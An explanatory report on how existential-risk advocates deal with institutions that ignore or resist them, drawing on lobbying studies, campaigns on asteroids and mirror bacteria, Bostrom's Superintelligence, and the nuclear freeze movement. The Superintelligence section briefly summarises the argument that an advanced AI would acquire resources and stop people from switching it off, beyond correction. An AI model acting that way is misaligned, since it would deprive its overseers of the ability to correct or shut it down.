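# Existential-Risk Advocacy When Institutions Ignore or Resist It

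## Why institutions resist, and how influence is judged

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, which covers both natural dangers, such as asteroid impacts, and human-made ones, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Existential-risk advocacy is the effort to persuade governments, companies or the public to reduce these risks.

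Estimates of the danger vary widely. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. AI was the largest part of that risk, at one in ten, while nuclear war was one in a thousand. William MacAskill, a philosopher in the same movement, suggested a total below one percent. John Bliss reports both figures in *Existential Advocacy* (2024) and cautions that such estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

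Bliss, a law professor, spent three years studying the lawyers and policy advocates of this movement. The movement grew out of academic research at Oxford, and by 2024 it had produced dozens of non-profit organisations, student groups at several leading universities and a few large grant-makers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Other groups are tiny. The Legal Priorities Project, which Bliss followed most closely, had about twelve people at its staff meetings. Advocates publish research, collect signatures, advise governments, draft laws and prepare lawsuits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers governments a draft treaty.

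### Why these risks meet resistance

One advocate told Bliss that lawmakers, on hearing about extinction, often ask how they can think about it with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". Bliss did not interview the lawmakers, but others in the study described the same thing. One said that people in politics work on a 24-hour cycle and regard a year as the long term.

Existential risks are harder to lobby about than other distant problems, partly because advocates have no past human extinction to point to, whereas a campaign for flood defences can show photographs of the last flood. Governments also cannot learn by trial and error when the first error would be final. Advocates therefore rely on expert opinion. The draft treaty cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction,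 if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

Opinion is weaker evidence than an event, and sceptics can dispute it directly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* disputes recent versions of the argument that capable AI agents would tend to seek power, and argues that policy interest needs a stronger case. Other critics say that existential-risk advocacy distracts from present injustice. That criticism grew in late 2022 after the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor who was later convicted of fraud. A legislator who says no may therefore be short-sighted, or may have considered the case and found it too weak.

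Also, many of the beneficiaries do not exist yet. Most social movements begin with the people who suffer the harm, and future generations cannot vote, donate or write to a newspaper. This point can be overstated, since extinction would also kill everyone alive, and many of Bliss's interviewees made that argument too. But the living beneficiaries are spread over the world, so each government is tempted to leave the expense to others.

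The costs, by contrast, fall now, and on organised interests. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), a study of lobbying in Washington, gives an example. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted sulphur in petrol by 90 percent, refiners who needed expensive new equipment lobbied hard to soften the rule but failed. Every pollution law meets this kind of opposition, but car manufacturers supported the sulphur rule and the emissions could be measured. A campaign to prevent extinction often has no comparable ally or measurement.

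### Five kinds of resistance

Resistance takes several forms, and a tactic that works against one may be useless against another. The examples below come from the disputes that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, and none concerns an existential risk.

| Kind | Example | Response it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | An industry association wanted faster tax write-offs for computers and could not get Congress to pay attention. | Persist |
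| Polite deferral | Labor Secretary Elaine Chao promised new workplace-injury rules and then let the matter drop. | Offer a smaller step |
| Refusal | Congress struck from an Africa trade bill a clause allowing generic AIDS drugs. | Find another venue |
| Veto | President Clinton promised to veto repeal of the federal estate tax. | Raise the cost of refusal |
| Active opposition | The pilots' union met every member of the key committees to stop a later retirement age. | Defend oneself |

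A nonresponsive actor is an institution that stays silent or defers, answering without taking a position. An obstructive actor works against the campaign, for example by veto, counter-lobbying or legal pressure. An institution that simply refuses falls between the two, because it has taken a position but does nothing more.

Persistence keeps a proposal ready for a better moment but does little to bring that moment about. Farm groups that wanted to sell to Cuba had allies reintroduce their bill in each Congress from 2001, but by late 2007 it had not come close to passing. A smaller step can produce results sooner. In 1999, health professionals who wanted standard insurance to cover infant hearing tests obtained money for 22 state grants of roughly $150,000 each, which they treated as a first step.

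When one institution refuses a demand, a campaign can take it to another that has the power to act, which is called a venue shift. After Congress dropped the AIDS-drug clause, its supporters got the same provision from President Clinton by executive order. A veto point, meaning a person or body whose refusal alone can stop a proposal, is harder to get around. The campaign must change how that person weighs the decision or wait for a successor. Republicans planned to force a decision on estate tax repeal just before their party convention, so that Clinton would be blamed for blocking it. Clinton still refused, and repeal became law only under George W. Bush.

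A campaign with active opponents needs allies, answers to hostile claims and sometimes lawyers. ACT UP, an AIDS group with no lobbyists or paid staff, faced the drug industry's main trade association over the generic-drug clause. Other citizen groups sided with ACT UP, which made the contest much less lopsided.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that proposals usually failed when nobody mobilised against them, because those who preferred the existing policy could count on general inattention to protect it. The arrival of opponents may therefore mean that a campaign has begun to matter.

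### Inside and outside strategies

An inside strategy seeks influence through meetings, briefings, drafting and expert advice, while an outside strategy uses publicity, protest, petitions, elections or courts. Washington lobbyists rely mainly on inside strategies. In the study by Baumgartner and colleagues, 85 percent of the groupings that sought policy change personally contacted members of Congress or their staff, and 48 percent drafted legislative language. Only 22 percent ran a public relations campaign.

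Outside pressure can make refusal harder for an official who would otherwise ignore a briefing. It can also fail publicly if an organisation calls on its members and few respond, which shows its opponents that the issue is minor. A coalition for science education could in theory reach 800,000 to a million members of professional societies, but it asked 7,000 known activists to write letters.

The advocates whom Bliss studied also kept working inside institutions because they feared that "going broad" would politicise the issue and weaken their habits of careful, unemotional reasoning. Bliss thinks this caution has a drawback, because scholars of social movements find that strong feeling and a clear grievance draw people in. Working inside institutions and building public support can also help each other. Campaigners for same-sex marriage in the United States built public support through local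 legislative campaigns, which may have made it easier for judges to rule in their favour.

To choose among tactics, the lawyers at the Legal Priorities Project worked backwards. They first picked a cause by asking how many people it affected, how neglected it was and whether anyone could make progress on it. Early in the study this led them to engineered pandemics, and they later turned to AI as openings for legal and political action appeared. Then they wrote down an end goal, that "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded", and asked what would have to happen first. One chain ran as follows:

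- Policymakers must know and value research on existential risk.
- For that, the group needs relationships with policymakers, and affiliates who take up careers in policy.
- For that, it needs ties to the organisations already doing policy outreach.

The group wrote in its own report that the end goal was "far too vague" to guide decisions by itself. The exercise was useful because it linked each day's task to a purpose and made the group drop tasks that served none. Such a map is still a series of assumptions. It may assume, for example, that officials will act on research they know and value, when they may do nothing about it.

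Bliss conducted 53 interviews, observed the Legal Priorities Project for five months in 2021 and 2022 (covering 59 online meetings), and visited more than twenty conferences and workshops. This is good evidence of how advocates think but rather poor evidence of what they achieve. During the study, Bliss moved from observer to participant and joined the group's strategic discussions. Bliss broadly shares the group's concern and concedes that a warm relationship probably colours some interpretations. Bliss credits these advocates with a leading role in many recent measures on AI and existential risk, but omits most details of specific projects for confidentiality, so readers cannot check the claim.

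### How often campaigns succeed

A base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs across a whole class of cases, is a better guide to results. Accounts of lobbying tend to start from famous victories or scandals, so they misrepresent the odds. Baumgartner and colleagues tried to avoid this by sampling whatever issues lobbyists happened to be working on.

US law requires organisations that lobby above a minimum level to report the issues they work on. The team drew a random sample of organisations from these reports, giving the most active the greatest chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue that had come up most recently in their work. An organisation working on a hundred issues was more likely to be sampled, but each of its issues was less likely to be the one named, so the two effects cancelled out. Of the 173 lobbyists approached, 98 took part, giving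 98 issues that ranged from trade relations with China to the sale of bear organs. The team interviewed 315 people between 1999 and 2002, identified 214 "sides" (sets of people who wanted the same result, whether or not they worked together) and followed each issue for about four years.

Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 (59 percent) after four. When policy did change, the change was usually large. It was modest on 13 issues and significant on 27, meaning that it had a big effect on the people concerned and that its advocates tended to get most of what they wanted. Baumgartner and colleagues explain the pattern by the scarcity of attention. Officials have far more problems than they have time to address, and they rarely reopen a settled policy. Once enough of them believe that a policy is seriously flawed and that others are about to act, they tend to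 act together, and by then a small adjustment hardly seems worth the trouble.

In the synopsis of the book, Baumgartner and colleagues report that resources explain less than five percent of the difference between success and failure. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 percent of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 percent, both close to chance.

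Money may still matter. Rich organisations often opposed each other and often had poor allies, which makes any link between wealth and winning harder to see. Past spending may also have shaped the policies that rich organisations were now defending. Resources look more important in the few contests where one side had far more of them. With such an advantage, defenders of existing policy preserved it in six of seven cases, while challengers won change in five of twelve.

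The president's position mattered more. In the team's statistical model, a typical side seeking change had a 24 percent chance of getting some within two years if the administration was not defending existing policy, and a 6 percent chance if it was.

The findings call for caution, partly because the sample leans towards Congress and, as Baumgartner and colleagues accept, probably undercounts disputes in courts and agencies. Their models also predict success poorly, and the four-year model for sides seeking change has almost no explanatory power. They count officials' support among a side's resources, but much of lobbying is an effort to win that support, so it may be a result of success as much as a cause. Change on 41 percent of issues within four years could also be seen as a lot. Ten issues moved from no change to significant change in the second two years alone, so a longer study would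 presumably have found more.

Even so, the figures are a sensible starting point for any campaign. They describe professionals, many of them well funded, working on issues they thought worthwhile, and in most cases nothing changed for four years. A new group should expect the same unless it can explain why its case is stronger than usual. A single campaign's success rate is probably lower than 41 percent, because on 22 issues several sides wanted different changes and could not all have won.

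How far the rate applies to existential risk is less certain. The sample includes no lobbying of foreign parliaments, state legislatures or companies, few foreign-policy issues, and no large strategic defence issues. Nearly all the disputes concerned adjustments to existing programmes, whereas advocates on AI or engineered organisms often want rules where none exist. New rules could be easier to win, because there may be no old programme with its own defenders, or harder, because no official is already responsible for the issue. The sample also left out ideas so hopeless that no lobbyist was working on them, and some existential-risk proposals may have started as such ideas. Repeated attempts raise the odds of success only to the extent that they do not all meet the same obstacle.

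### Intermediate outcomes and counterfactual influence

A base rate measures how often policy changes, but it doesn't show whether a campaign caused a change. Judging that requires distinguishing intermediate outcomes from counterfactual influence. An intermediate outcome is a step that may lead to the change a campaign wants, such as a signature, a debate or a news story. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the campaign.

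The lawyers in Bliss's study tried to estimate what difference their work would make before they acted. When they considered commenting on a United Nations declaration on future generations, they debated at length whether their comments would change anything and what else they could do with the time.

Suppose a group of five people asks a parliament to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. In a year, the group briefs 60 members, 25 of them sign a statement, and a newspaper runs the story. Parliament then passes the rule. The briefings, signatures and story are intermediate outcomes. If the health ministry had drafted the rule before the first briefing and would have got it passed in the same month anyway, the group had no counterfactual influence, even though it got everything it wanted. If the rule had a 30 percent chance of passing without the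 campaign and a 45 percent chance with it, the group's influence was 15 percentage points, and would have been the same even if parliament had voted the rule down. If the rule would have passed three years later without the campaign, the group brought the checks forward by three years.

An observer sees the same 25 signatures and the same vote in all of these versions. Telling them apart requires evidence of what would have happened without the group, perhaps from the ministry's earlier drafts or from officials who changed their minds and have no reason to flatter it. A comparison with similar legislators whom nobody briefed is better still. Randomised trials of lobbying make this possible by choosing at random which legislators to brief.

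## Publishing to gain credibility: asteroids, mirror bacteria and Superintelligence

Publishing was the main tactic of the astronomers who warned of asteroid impacts, the biologists who warned of mirror bacteria, and Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* warned of advanced AI. Researchers can't run a randomized experiment on how landmark papers affect governments, so judging what publication achieves means following individual cases and asking what else was going on at the time.

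Publication can help a small group gain credibility and allies. Readers who have no time to check an argument have some reason to take it seriously if a journal or university press has published it. A civil servant who proposes work on an odd-sounding danger can cite the publication to show colleagues where the idea came from. Co-authors become allies who lend their reputations and usually know people in other fields. But authors cannot allocate public funds, ban an experiment or choose their readers. A reader may accept that a danger is real and still draw the opposite conclusion from the authors about what to do.

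### Asteroids

Astronomers knew long before 1980 that some asteroids cross the Earth's path, but few looked for them. The first major search began only in 1973, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022).

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, the geologist Walter Alvarez and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel published a paper in *Science* that gave people a stronger reason to look for asteroids. The metal iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. The team measured it in the thin layer of clay that dates from the extinction of the dinosaurs, and found 20 to 160 times the background level at sites in Italy, Denmark and New Zealand. They concluded that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block sunlight and stop plants growing.

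Many palaeontologists disputed this for years. The case became much stronger in 1991, when geologists identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico. Officials were slower to take an interest in future impacts. NASA held a workshop on the danger in 1981 but never formally published the report. Astronomers who raised the subject in Washington complained of a "giggle factor".

In March 1989 an asteroid about 300 metres wide passed within some 700,000 kilometres of the Earth, and nobody saw it until it had gone by. After this near miss, Congress asked NASA to study how to find such objects. A committee under the NASA scientist David Morrison published the Spaceguard report in 1992, taking the name from an Arthur C. Clarke novel. It proposed six new telescopes, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years they would find at least 90 percent of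 the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, which are large enough to ruin harvests worldwide. Congress did not fund the network.

In July 1994, fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark scars, some as large as the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. That same week, a committee of the House of Representatives voted to ask NASA for a plan to catalogue the large near-Earth objects within ten years. The NASA officials Landis, Johnson and Fast write in *NASA's NEAR-EARTH OBJECT (NEO) OBSERVATIONS PROGRAM* that the agency founded its search programme in the aftermath of the collision.

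NASA still did not adopt the goal of finding 90 percent of kilometre-sized asteroids within ten years until May 1998. Two months earlier there had been a false alarm over asteroid 1997 XF11. The Minor Planet Center, the worldwide clearing house for asteroid observations, meant to alert only astronomers, but news outlets wrongly suggested that the Earth was doomed, as EarthSky recounts. In 2005 Congress went further and passed an Act requiring NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020.

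Astronomers have now found roughly 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, but fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres. NASA reached the 1998 goal for kilometre-wide asteroids about three years late. It missed the 2020 deadline for the 140-metre goal by a wide margin, largely because Congress had set that goal without funding it. In 2007 NASA told Congress that it could not afford to start a new search programme.

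The comet probably explains most of the timing, since Congress left the Spaceguard proposal unfunded for two years but the House committee acted within days of the first impact on Jupiter. The report deserves credit for the content, because NASA's 1998 goal repeated its target almost unchanged, and legislators who had just seen pictures of Jupiter were unlikely to have worked out that figure themselves. The Alvarez paper's influence is harder to establish. It made the consequences of an impact vivid, but a search was already under way when it came out, and the Spaceguard report followed only twelve years later.

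By 1998, electronic cameras and an existing US Air Force telescope let NASA pursue the goal for a few million dollars a year, without the six new telescopes. The astronomers were also partly responsible for their own luck. Carolyn Shoemaker, Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy found the comet in 1993 while hunting for near-Earth objects, which gave observatories more than a year to prepare to watch it hit Jupiter. Later events mattered too. NASA took formal responsibility for defending the planet in 2016, three years after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, 2022).

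### Mirror bacteria

The campaign against mirror bacteria has had no visible event, like a comet impact, to demonstrate the danger. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life, as a left hand is of a right. Immune systems and natural predators recognise microbes largely by molecular shape, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop them. According to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, most experts think nobody could make one for another ten to thirty years.

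Scientists published warnings about mirror bacteria long before anyone acted on them. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), a talk on behalf of the present campaign, cites a 1992 letter to *Science* that told "synthesizers of life" to consider the matter in detail before they started. A 2010 article in *Wired* raised the danger again. Yet in February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation and chose mirror bacteria. A team that included Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, then won about $4 million in grants to work towards making them. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, later recalled that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist had attended the meeting.

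The mirror-life warning that finally got an answer began with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, according to Ornes (2026) in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Open Philanthropy had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and in 2019 it began to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to work on biosecurity, including mirror life. In February 2022, Esvelt described the concern to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that it was mistaken. Relman could not find a flaw in it, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he asked.

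By early 2024 a larger group, including Adamala, was trying to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Relman and a colleague from Open Philanthropy visited Glass, who realised that two decades of work on synthetic cells could help cause a catastrophe. "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill," Glass told Ornes.

In December 2024 the group published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which recommended that research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be allowed, and that funders say they will not support it. It also proposed controls on some of the steps towards creating them, but no new limits on most work with single mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make useful drugs. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, 16 members of national academies and researchers who had hoped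 to create mirror bacteria one day. The paper said that most of the authors had at first been sceptical of the danger. A 299-page technical report set out the evidence, and the authors invited other scientists to find mistakes in it.

The *Science* article was a Policy Forum, a format for arguments about policy, and reported no new experiments. Its authority came from the technical report and the names attached. Before publication, members of the group also briefed White House officials, the National Security Agency, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments. Glass said they were trying "to not blindside anybody".

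Institutions responded much faster than they had to warnings about asteroids. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent mirror life. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis that year and supported its key findings. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. According to ECOticias, an environmental news site, the recommendation came from UNESCO's bioethics committee, which can advise governments but cannot bind them.

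The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and several other American funders took similar positions, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for clear "red lines" and suggested a global forum to set them. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter of biosecurity groups, reports that the British government has since committed to work on the risk. It also reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and a Chinese arms control association jointly declared that nobody should ever create such organisms.

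Publication gave officials a source they could cite, which a conversation could not have done. The World Health Organization (WHO) relied on the paper for *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) and quoted its central recommendation almost in full. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, described the paper's call for a moratorium in a publication titled *Mirror Life*.

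Some of these responses are not independent of the campaign. Eleven of the paper's authors advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that continues the work with funding from Coefficient Giving, the Sloan Foundation and others. Sloan was already an ally when it refused to fund mirror microbes, having made a grant for the scientists' dialogues in 2024. The Dialogues Fund also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop, and it provides the secretariat for a policy working group at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The German committee's review is the closest to an independent check.

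Some scientists remain unconvinced. At the National Academies workshop in September 2025, one speaker said significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and others wanted experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. The record of the meeting, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), presents no consensus. Andrew Ellington, a biologist at the University of Texas, thinks mirror bacteria would struggle to find food and face fierce competition from natural ones. He told Ornes that mirror bacteria ranked "about position 382" on a list of likely harms to humanity. Alexander Titus, who sits on a US national commission on biotechnology, told Zadeh that warnings about mirror bacteria distract from biological threats that people can already measure.

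The campaign has nevertheless changed what scientists do. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Some of the people who stopped had won grants for it. Because they changed their minds against their own professional interest, this is unusually good evidence that they would not have done so without the campaign. But Adamala and Glass were persuaded by private argument, before anything was published. The effect of publication is easier to see in the later decisions of funders and international bodies.

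Those decisions are intermediate outcomes. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still lists legislation and treaties among the things American policymakers should start on. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that a real halt needs "something with teeth". Lentzos would look to funders and academic publishers for that, because a scientist without money or a place to publish cannot continue for long, at least openly.

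The wider public hardly noticed the warning, although *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* covered it. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth expected an outcry and told Zadeh it was "shocking" that none came. This does not seem to have held the campaign back, since it was aimed at scientists, funders and international officials, who read *Science* or hear from people who do.

### Superintelligence

Bostrom reached a far larger audience but had less influence over what his readers did next. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. The title refers to AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Bostrom argued that a machine could be extremely capable and still pursue almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reason to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off. If one system pulled far enough ahead, nobody could correct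 it. Its makers would therefore have to get its goals right in advance, which they did not know how to do.

Before *Superintelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, and others had made similar arguments online for more than a decade, mostly to one another. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits the book with carrying these concerns from blogs to the *New York Times* bestseller list. Because the arguments stayed much the same, the case gives a rough idea of what an Oxford philosopher and a university press can add. Elon Musk recommended the book within weeks of publication, and Bill Gates did so the next year. In January 2015 prominent AI researchers met people worried about existential risk at a conference in Puerto Rico, and Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. The worry still drew scorn from some, including Andrew Ng, then chief scientist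 at the Chinese company Baidu, who compared it to fear of overpopulation on Mars.

The comparison is rough because other things also changed in 2014. Machine learning was improving fast, and Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that aimed to build general intelligence, in January. That spring, before the book came out, Stephen Hawking, two other physicists and the AI researcher Stuart Russell warned about superintelligent machines in the press. AI risk would probably have become a respectable subject without Bostrom, though perhaps later and with less agreement on what the problem was.

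A more serious charge is that the book encouraged people to build what it warned about. Transformer states that the book "partially motivated OpenAI's founding", but gives no evidence. There is some evidence in what Sam Altman wrote before the founding. In a February 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing on the topic. In May he told Musk, in an email that later became public through a lawsuit, that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December.

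This shows that a founder admired the book, took the danger seriously and decided to build, but it doesn't show that the book was the deciding factor. The rival named in the email was Google, which had bought DeepMind before the book appeared. DeepMind was founded in 2010, so a book published in 2014 cannot have inspired it. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and with being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The charge therefore seems stronger against writing on AI risk as a whole than against this one book.

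Bostrom's reasoning left room for the founders' conclusion. If the first superintelligence might settle everyone's future, a reader who expects somebody to build it soon has a motive to build it first and more carefully. Bostrom warned that a race would tempt developers to skimp on safety, and urged them to collaborate for the benefit of all. Readers with the money and skill to build AI could accept that superintelligence was dangerous but still discount his advice. Transformer notes that many people in AI safety had long preferred to work quietly because they feared publicity might set off a race.

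### Did publishing work because nobody had much to lose?

These results may differ because publishing works when nobody has much to lose. Looking for asteroids cost little and threatened no industry. Cuéllar and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria seem to offer few benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave states an advantage that many were reluctant to give up. The Nuclear Threat Initiative likewise refers to mirror life's "absence of practical benefit" in arguing for early rules. Advanced AI, by contrast, promised enormous profits and power.

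Comparisons within each case support the explanation better, because the subject stays the same. NASA met the cheap goal for kilometre-sized asteroids and missed the expensive one for smaller objects, even though an Act of Congress required the second. Agreement on mirror life also breaks down when a ban would make somebody lose something. Hardly anyone defends making a mirror bacterium, but scientists dispute whether to forbid certain components that could bring one closer. One of these components might speed up drug discovery. Zadeh reports that Ting Zhu, who runs a laboratory at Westlake University in China, has pursued it for ten years and has warned against hasty bans. Adamala would stop research before it reaches that component. Cuéllar and colleagues caution that some scientists may have vested interests in their own lines of research, and want policymakers to consult other people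 too.

Low stakes were not enough to prompt action, though. In 1992 few people stood to lose anything by heeding the letter about mirror life, and the Spaceguard telescopes were cheap for a space project, yet neither warning led to action at the time. Baumgartner and colleagues likewise found that proposals nobody opposed could still fail in Washington for lack of attention. A comet eventually helped the astronomers make their case, while the biologists had a patient funder and nearly three years of private persuasion before they published.

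People do sometimes stop work that benefits them. Adamala and other researchers dropped a goal that had attracted grants. In the 1970s geneticists paused some of the most promising experiments in their field, which moved genes between organisms, and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on rules. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that participants in the meeting, a favourite example of scientific self-restraint, did not start on guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability. In both cases the people who had to stop were a fairly small group who could judge the evidence for themselves. AI developers were competing companies, and each could justify continuing on the grounds that the others would.

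The cases differed in the quality of their evidence as well as in the interests at stake. Asteroid impacts have left craters, and biologists can test parts of the case against mirror bacteria on single molecules. Bostrom was reasoning about machines that nobody had built. With only three cases, all well known, no one can say how much of the difference in results came from weaker evidence and how much from stronger interests. The mirror-life campaign may soon provide a better test, because its next demand is limits on research that some scientists consider useful. If interests explain the difference, those limits should be much harder to win than a promise not to build an organism that almost nobody wants.

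## Nuclear weapons: the freeze campaign and the ban treaty

Campaigners against nuclear weapons ask governments to give up something they value, and have met far stronger resistance than the astronomers or the mirror-life biologists did. Two of their campaigns responded to refusal in opposite ways. In the early 1980s, the American freeze campaign tried to turn voters against a president who would not stop the arms race. In the 2010s, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) stopped waiting for the nuclear-armed governments and helped other states write a ban without them.

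### A proposal simple enough to vote on

By the end of 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union were both preparing new nuclear missiles, and relations between them were worsening. Several American peace groups wanted their own country to stop building nuclear weapons whatever the Soviets did. That December, Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told the groups to ask both superpowers to stop together. If the groups did so, she recalled saying, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, treats that speech as the catalyst for the freeze movement.

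Forsberg's four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union adopt a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft meant mainly to carry them. She later specified that both countries would also stop making plutonium and uranium for warheads. They could maintain their existing weapons until they agreed on reductions.

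Forsberg argued that neither side would lose by stopping, because the two arsenals were roughly equal. New missiles would upset that balance because they would be better able to destroy the other side's weapons, and leaders in a crisis might then fire first. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze* (*Scientific American*, 1982), Forsberg added that a complete halt would be easier to verify by satellite and inspection, because an inspector who found a new missile would not have to work out whether it was a permitted type.

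The freeze proposal was deliberately simple. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people," Forsberg told a reporter for Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. Earlier arms treaties set ceilings on various kinds of launcher, which few voters could follow. A bilateral freeze also answered the charge that America would be disarming alone.

The freeze proposal was simple, but according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a history from the mid-1980s, nobody ever wrote an authoritative, detailed version of it. Some arms-control experts objected that a freeze would take years to negotiate and would distract from SALT II, a treaty the superpowers had signed but the Senate had not ratified. Others shared those doubts but endorsed the freeze to push President Ronald Reagan into talks.

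### From town meetings to Congress

Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a four-year plan to win over peace groups, then large interest groups, then the general public, and only then enter elections. Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts moved sooner, collecting 12,000 signatures to put the freeze on the November 1980 ballot, where it won by 59 percent to 41. The historian Henry Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it also carried 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Reagan the same day. Hardly anyone had noticed Forsberg's paper before the vote. Organisers now had evidence that they could reach Reagan voters, and they set up their headquarters in St Louis to avoid looking like an East Coast peace group.

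Town meetings had no power to stop a missile programme, but they could vote on one within weeks, and each vote gave the local paper a story and set a precedent for other towns. By March 1982, according to Time, the freeze had passed in 257 New England town meetings, 31 city councils and six state legislatures. By November 1983, according to Wittner, it had passed in more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures.

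On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people rallied for the freeze in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament. It was the largest political demonstration the country had seen. That autumn, ten states voted on the freeze and nine approved it. The votes covered about a third of the American electorate. In California the freeze won by only four points, after supporters had spent about $2 million on advertising. One activist there complained that the money had gone to commercials when it could have built a network that could produce a hundred letters at a moment's notice.

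Part of this growth was a reaction to the new administration, which opposed the campaign. Its officials had talked about fighting and surviving a nuclear war, and were slow to open negotiations with Moscow. This frightened people, and Forsberg gave them a specific proposal to sign.

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield, with allies in the House of Representatives, introduced a freeze resolution in Congress on 10 March 1982. It was already weaker than Forsberg's text because it asked the superpowers to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze. The House rejected a similar measure that August by 204 votes to 202. Freeze supporters then claimed a gain of 20 to 30 House seats in the November elections, but the deep recession would have cost Reagan's party seats anyway.

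In May 1983 the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. One amendment would have ended the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. The next week Congress authorised money for the MX, a ten-warhead missile that a real freeze would have stopped. In October the Republican-controlled Senate set the freeze aside by 58 to 40.

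Activists also had some success in influencing military spending. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credits the movement with Congress's refusal in December 1982 to pay for immediate production of the MX, the first time a modern president had lost a vote on a major weapon. But Congress had only delayed the money. In December 1983 the campaign decided to go beyond resolutions and ask Congress to cut off funds for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new missiles, as long as the Soviets stopped too. Members could no longer vote for both the freeze and the MX, and the number of supporters in Congress fell. Much of the earlier support had evidently depended on members not having to choose between the two.

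### Reagan's counter-campaign

Reagan opposed the freeze, arguing that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would lock in its lead and remove its reason to negotiate reductions. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* dismissed the idea as "a false answer" to real problems. Reagan backed a rival resolution that called for a freeze only after both sides had cut their forces to equal levels. That resolution, which won in August 1982, let members of Congress vote for something called a freeze without halting any American weapon.

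The Reagan administration also worked to obstruct the campaign. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group drawn from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies, and told its members to travel the country speaking against the freeze. Before Wisconsin's vote, officials telephoned the governor and placed articles in newspapers. In November 1982 Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence of Soviet direction, and a declassified FBI report later supported this.

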